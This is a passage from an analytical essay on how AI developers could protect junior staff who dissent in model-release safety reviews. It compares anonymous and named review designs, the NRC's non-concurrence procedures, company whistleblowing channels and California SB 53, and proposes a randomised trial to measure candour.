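The effect of losing credit is mostly conjecture. Some respondents to the 2022 survey argued that reviewers write better reviews when colleagues can appreciate them for it. Suppose an ambitious analyst puts the expected harm from annoying her director at 3 and the expected benefit of a reputation for catching errors at 5. She would rather sign, and a rule that hides her name makes her less likely to write anything. But signing doesn't guarantee credit. At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), staff can file formal objections under their own names, yet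 only 58 percent of staff surveyed in 2015 thought that employees got positive recognition for raising concerns, according to an internal study released in the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018).

People may give unsigned claims less weight, but there is almost no evidence either way. Reviewers in both halves of the 2022 trial felt that colleagues took them about equally seriously. But every comment in the anonymous half was unsigned, and on a panel where most people sign, a lone unsigned comment may look like gossip. Some respondents also reported that well-known researchers had revealed their identities in anonymous discussions to sway the other reviewers. If senior people on a company panel did this, readers would soon assume that every unsigned comment came from someone junior, and anonymity would no longer conceal rank.

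No experiment has tested the worry about records, which follows from how investigations work. A company can keep the text and date of an anonymous warning, but investigators can't interview its author, and nobody can check whether that person's earlier warnings were right. Official inquiries do request records of staff warnings. In September 2026, a letter released by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) requested the NRC staff's formal written objections as part of an inquiry into the agency's rewriting of its safety rules. Politicians may therefore one day read the objections that staff sign.

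### Hiding a name from some people only

The simplest protection is to have everyone write down a judgment before anyone senior speaks. Names stay visible, so the panel can still credit reviewers, record who said what and ask them questions, and an objection is on paper before its author can be talked out of it. But this isn't enough on its own. Reviewers in both halves of the 2022 trial wrote their scores first, and decisions in the named half still leaned further towards senior reviewers than those in the anonymous half. Writing first also doesn't protect an analyst whose director reads her score afterwards and resents it.

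A company could instead give the names only to a chair with no stake in the release and no say over the commenters' pay. The chair could pass on questions, confirm that a commenter had read the raw test results, and keep a sealed record of who gave each warning. This would avoid most of the problems above and, unlike the 2022 arrangement, would hide names from the decision-maker. None of the trials covered here tested it. A careless chair could expose everyone, and one survey respondent described a meta-reviewer who had revealed a reviewer's identity in a discussion that was supposed to be anonymous. A chair who summarises comments could also soften them, so commenters should see what the panel receives.

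*Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018) recommended that the NRC appoint an ombudsman, as NASA, the US Food and Drug Administration and the drug company Pfizer had done. The main aim was to settle disagreements informally, and Harrison did not give secrecy as a reason for the appointment.

Revealing names after the decision, as a few respondents to the 2022 survey proposed, restores the credit and the record. It helps someone who fears being talked down by a senior colleague during the discussion, but does much less for someone worried about next year's promotion round, since she knows from the start that her name will come out. The Federal Reserve waits five years before publishing its transcripts, and newer members still became more cautious. A company could let authors choose afterwards whether to be named, but people whose warnings came true would be more likely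 to step forward, making the warnings on record look more accurate than they were.

Outside reviewers don't depend on the developer for promotion, so they can sign what they write. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) recommends involving outsiders whose explicit job is to find flaws in a developer's argument, since developers have blind spots about their own systems. Timing can limit what outsiders achieve. Under its current policy, Anthropic sends a Risk Report to outside reviewers within a week of submitting it to the Board and the Trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. The chief executive has already approved the report when reviewers receive it, although Anthropic aims in future to finish outside reviews before the Board's own review. Outsiders also have to interview a junior analyst to find out what she knows, and then somebody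 must decide who may learn what she told them.

### Delphi rounds

In the Delphi method, experts answer a question separately, a coordinator sends back a summary, and the experts revise their answers over several rounds. The summary usually omits names. Barrett and colleagues propose using a version of it to judge how likely the claims in a safety case are to be true. One of their examples is the claim that a company would take a model offline within a day of its safety case failing. To judge that, an expert has to predict whether executives would accept the cost, and a junior employee may not want her name on a frank opinion about this.

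They also show how much one hidden doubt can matter. One small piece of a safety case had seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95 percent confident in its conclusion, they needed about 99.3 percent confidence in each component, because 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. Suppose an analyst who knows one component well would privately give it only 90 percent. If the panel heard her and agreed, its confidence in the conclusion would fall to 0.993⁶ × 0.9, or about 86 percent.

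Barrett and colleagues' own experiment can't show whether Delphi rounds make staff more candid, because its panel was made up of language models, which have no careers to protect. The panel consisted of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, playing 40 kinds of expert. On 100 forecasting questions, its probabilities matched how often events happened more closely than those on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a mix of models and human experts might do better still, but they did not test one.

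Some of their rules would be risky with human experts. They stopped the rounds once the standard deviation of the estimates, a measure of their spread, fell below 10 percentage points. Suppose seven people put the chance that a safeguard fails at 2 percent, and one person puts it at 30 percent. The standard deviation is just over 9 points, so the panel would count as reaching consensus in the first round. The average would be 5.5 percent, and nobody would have asked why one member's estimate was 15 times as high as everyone else's.

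They also gave more weight to experts whose answers changed less between rounds. That rewards stability in a model, but in people it could reward a director who never reconsiders. An unnamed summary also still puts pressure on people. In the grant-review experiment, reviewers moved towards invented scores that had no names attached. A company that uses Delphi rounds should therefore keep everyone's first answer, show the panel the full spread, and ask whoever is furthest from the middle to explain why.

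### Named dissent at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The NRC relies mainly on signed objections, which it promises to answer in writing. Under its Non-Concurrence Process, an employee who helped write or review a draft can refuse to agree when managers circulate it for sign-off. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Chillin’ at the NRC*, the employee's name then appears on the document with a note of non-concurrence, and the form the employee files triggers a formal written response.

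A Differing Professional Opinion challenges a position the NRC has already adopted. An employee dissatisfied with the answer to a non-concurrence can file one and appeal its outcome to the executive director for operations. The NRC accepts anonymous Differing Professional Opinions, but Harrison concluded that confidentiality was not practical for non-concurrences. That makes sense, because so few people sign off on each draft that colleagues could easily work out who had refused.

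Guaranteeing a reply helps more with the feeling that objecting is futile than with the fear of objecting, because the employee knows that somebody must read her objection and answer it. Her objection may still have no influence on the decision. The managers and staff whom Harrison interviewed largely agreed that the NRC would keep both procedures even if they never changed a decision, because it values giving staff a formal way to be heard. That is a respectable reason to keep them, but it may not reassure an analyst who wants to stop a release.

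In the 2015 survey, which 70 percent of staff answered, about 62 percent of respondents were willing to use these procedures and about 15 percent were not. Of those who were unwilling, 82 percent, or about one in eight of all respondents, gave fear of negative consequences as a reason. Around a third thought that using the procedures harmed people's careers, and about half didn't know. But the share who thought it was usually safe to speak up at the NRC rose from 45 percent in 1998 to 77 percent in 2015, with no significant change after 2009.

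People who had filed objections were much less happy. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) reported that 75 percent of those who answered an internal survey said they had received poor performance reviews afterwards. The NRC's own study appears to describe the same survey, but in milder terms. It says respondents believed that filing had "adversely affected" their evaluations. An employee whose rating slipped from outstanding to good would fit only the second description.

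A later survey covered cases closed from 2014 to 2016. According to Utility Dive, which drew on an unredacted copy of the study, every respondent who had filed a Differing Professional Opinion felt excluded from work and passed over for advancement. The NRC had redacted these figures because it had invited so few people to take part that the figures might identify them. The surveys can't show how common reprisals were, because the numbers were so small and people with grievances may have been more likely to reply.

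The agency's inspector general found better evidence in a 2010 audit, which confirmed that several employees received lower ratings in the period right after they filed a non-concurrence. But some ratings fall every year anyway, and the auditors could not establish that the objections caused the drops. Comparing these employees with similar ones who had not objected would have helped.

The procedures are also slow. In 2000, the NRC's inspector general found that some Differing Professional Opinions had stayed open for years, and in 2018 Harrison found that the agency's tracking data supported complaints about delay. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) still called for quicker answers, and for replies scaled to each issue's importance for safety. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) describes a revision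 meant to shorten the process. A reply that takes months would be useless to an AI developer that releases a model every few weeks or months. A developer that copied these procedures would need to set a deadline for replies that falls before each release, and could keep the work manageable by answering minor objections in a paragraph.

The NRC's study also suggested that, instead of hiding employees' names, a small panel could check certain personnel decisions for possible reprisals before they took effect. In one example, a supervisor wants to lower an employee's communication rating because her non-concurrence was badly written. The panel would ask whether her other writing had also declined, and might advise against the lower rating if it had not. Some of the staff consulted for the study thought such a panel unnecessary. A similar panel at an AI developer could help protect junior staff's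 pay and promotion, but it couldn't stop colleagues from leaving someone out of meetings.

| Design | Who cannot see the author's name | What the panel keeps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written scores before discussion | Nobody | Credit, follow-up questions and the record | No protection from reprisal |
| Names known only to a neutral chair | The panel, the decision-maker and the team under review | Follow-up questions, a sealed record, and some assurance about expertise | Depends on one person's independence and discretion |
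| Names revealed after the decision | The panel and the decision-maker, until then | Credit and the record | Authors know they will be exposed |
| Delphi rounds | Other panel members | The record, if the coordinator keeps names | An average can bury a lone warning |
| Outside reviewers | Nobody | Credit, follow-up questions and the record | They lack inside knowledge and may come late |
| Named dissent with a written reply | Nobody | Credit, follow-up questions and the record | Fear of reprisal, and delay |

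For junior staff, the neutral chair looks the most promising of these options, because it is the only one that permanently hides an employee's name from her boss while still letting someone ask her questions. I base this judgment on the design alone, since nobody has measured how well it works. A neutral chair is also easy to combine with written scores and guaranteed replies.

### Anonymous reporting channels

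AI developers also run channels for anonymous reports, but people use these only once they have concluded that something is wrong. A panel needs an honest estimate from every member, including those who think the rules were followed and the model is probably fine.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as revised in July 2026, is the narrowest example. It lets staff submit "anonymous or identified reports regarding potential noncompliance with this policy". Staff can choose between recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the company must investigate promptly and update the Board every quarter. But an analyst who thinks Anthropic followed every step and still reached the wrong conclusion has no noncompliance to report. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists a separate forum for general safety concerns, but describes only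 the channel for violations as anonymous.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (January 12, 2026) covers not only misconduct but also good-faith concerns about safety, such as weak safeguards or new risks from a model's abilities. Staff can raise these anonymously through a service called the Integrity Line, and OpenAI tells them "we have no way to access the metadata to determine your identity". The company can send questions back through the same service without learning who the person is, so anonymity need not rule out follow-up.

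That promise covers metadata, but the content of a report may still identify its author. OpenAI's compliance team discusses safety concerns with subject-matter experts, who may well recognise which colleague would know a particular detail. For staff in the European Union, the policy also restricts sharing information from which someone could deduce the reporter's identity.

OpenAI prefers staff to raise safety concerns through ordinary discussion, because resolving them can be a "high context endeavor". When a concern comes through the Integrity Line, the compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It may pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or a board committee, or conclude that the right people have already considered it. An anonymous judgment that a model is unsafe therefore reaches the advisory group only if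 someone forwards it, and the group receives it as a complaint about a decision rather than as one of the opinions that shaped it.

*California SB 53* (2025), a law on the most capable AI models, requires large developers to have a process through which "a covered employee may anonymously disclose information". The employee must believe in good faith that the information shows either a violation of the law's rules for developers or a catastrophic risk that puts the public in "specific and substantial danger". The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute, in a single incident of certain kinds, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage.

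The developer must update the employee every month on its investigation and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing. Like the NRC's written reply, the monthly update does a little to counter the feeling that reporting is futile. But the law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and a vague unease about a test result would fall well short of its threshold.

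Little is known about how well any of these channels works. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) rightly notes that a policy is only a statement. AIWI, which campaigns for AI companies to publish such policies, wants them to track how many reports they receive, what share are anonymous and how often reporters suffer retaliation. The anonymous share would be especially useful, because if nearly all reports are anonymous, the company has probably not persuaded its staff that it is safe to sign them.

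### Why a developer can't repeat the 2022 trial

The obvious way to find out whether anonymity works in a company is to hide names in some release reviews and not in others, but no developer makes enough decisions. The number needed in each group is roughly

n = 2 × s² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²,

where d is the difference to detect and s² is the variance of the outcome from one decision to the next. The 1.96 sets the usual 5 percent threshold for significance, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of reaching it if the effect is real. In the 2022 trial, the difference in seniority influence was 0.149, and the published counts imply a variance of about 0.68. This gives

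n = 2 × 0.68 × 7.84 / 0.0222 ≈ 480,

or about 960 decisions in all. A developer that reviewed five releases a year would need 192 years. If the real effect is half as large, which is quite possible given how imprecise the estimate was, it would need four times as long.

### A trial a developer could run

A feasible trial would randomise individual questions and measure candour directly, by comparing what people tell the panel with what they tell someone in private. Suppose a company recruits 48 staff and divides them into eight panels, each with three junior and three senior members. Outside researchers take 20 questions from current reviews, such as how likely outside testers are to get past a certain safeguard within two weeks.

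For each question, the researchers randomly choose four panels to work under their own names. In the other four, only an outside chair knows who wrote what. The draw is constrained so that every panel is named for ten questions and anonymous for ten. Each question and each person then appears under both conditions, so hard questions and timid people can't be mistaken for an effect of anonymity.

On each question, everyone would:

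1. give the outside researchers a private estimate;
2. write an estimate and comments for the panel, which the chair releases all at once;
3. discuss the question in writing and give the panel a final estimate;
4. give the researchers a second private estimate.

The main result would be the average size of the gap between the final estimate each junior member gives the panel and their second private estimate. The researchers should choose this measure before the trial starts and report separately whether junior members understated or overstated the risk.

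This produces 160 discussions, 80 under each condition. Suppose the average gap among a panel's junior members varies between discussions with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, after allowing for differences between panels and questions. The standard error of the comparison is then 5 × √(2/80), or about 0.8 points, and the trial would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 2.2 points. If junior staff shade their estimates by 6 points when they sign, the trial could detect a fall to just under 4. The standard deviation of 5 points is a guess, and a small pilot should be run to estimate it.

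The same panels could also review six old documents with a planted flaw in each, three under their own names and three anonymously. Because the documents are old, nobody would rely on a corrupted one for a live decision. The 24 junior members would have 144 opportunities to report a flaw, 72 under each condition. If they noticed half of the flaws, and reported half of those when signing but four fifths when anonymous, the trial would have a little under an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. It would usually fail to detect a rise from half to three fifths. At 15 minutes a task, the trial would take each person about six and a half hours.

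Distrust of the private survey could still bias the result, even with outsiders running it. The gaps would then be small everywhere, which might wrongly suggest that there was no problem. The opening estimate could also change what people tell the panel. The researchers could check for this by skipping that estimate on a random quarter of the questions, since the main result uses only the two later estimates.

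Habits may carry over between the conditions too. An analyst who has disagreed with a director anonymously, and seen nothing bad happen, may find it easier to do so under her own name the next day. This would make the conditions look more alike than they are. The organisers of the 2022 trial avoided the problem by keeping each reviewer in one group, but a company with 24 junior participants has too few to split into groups.

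Senior staff who know that researchers are watching may listen more patiently than usual, and very frightened employees may not volunteer. Both would make anonymity look less useful than it is. The trial's questions are also easier to discuss than whether a release is worth the risk, so we may learn little from it about how candid staff would be on that.

The participants would also all come from one company, which would control what anyone else learned about the trial. The company should publish the plan in advance and let the outside researchers publish the results whatever they are, because a developer that finds its junior staff hold back about safety has an obvious reason to keep that quiet.
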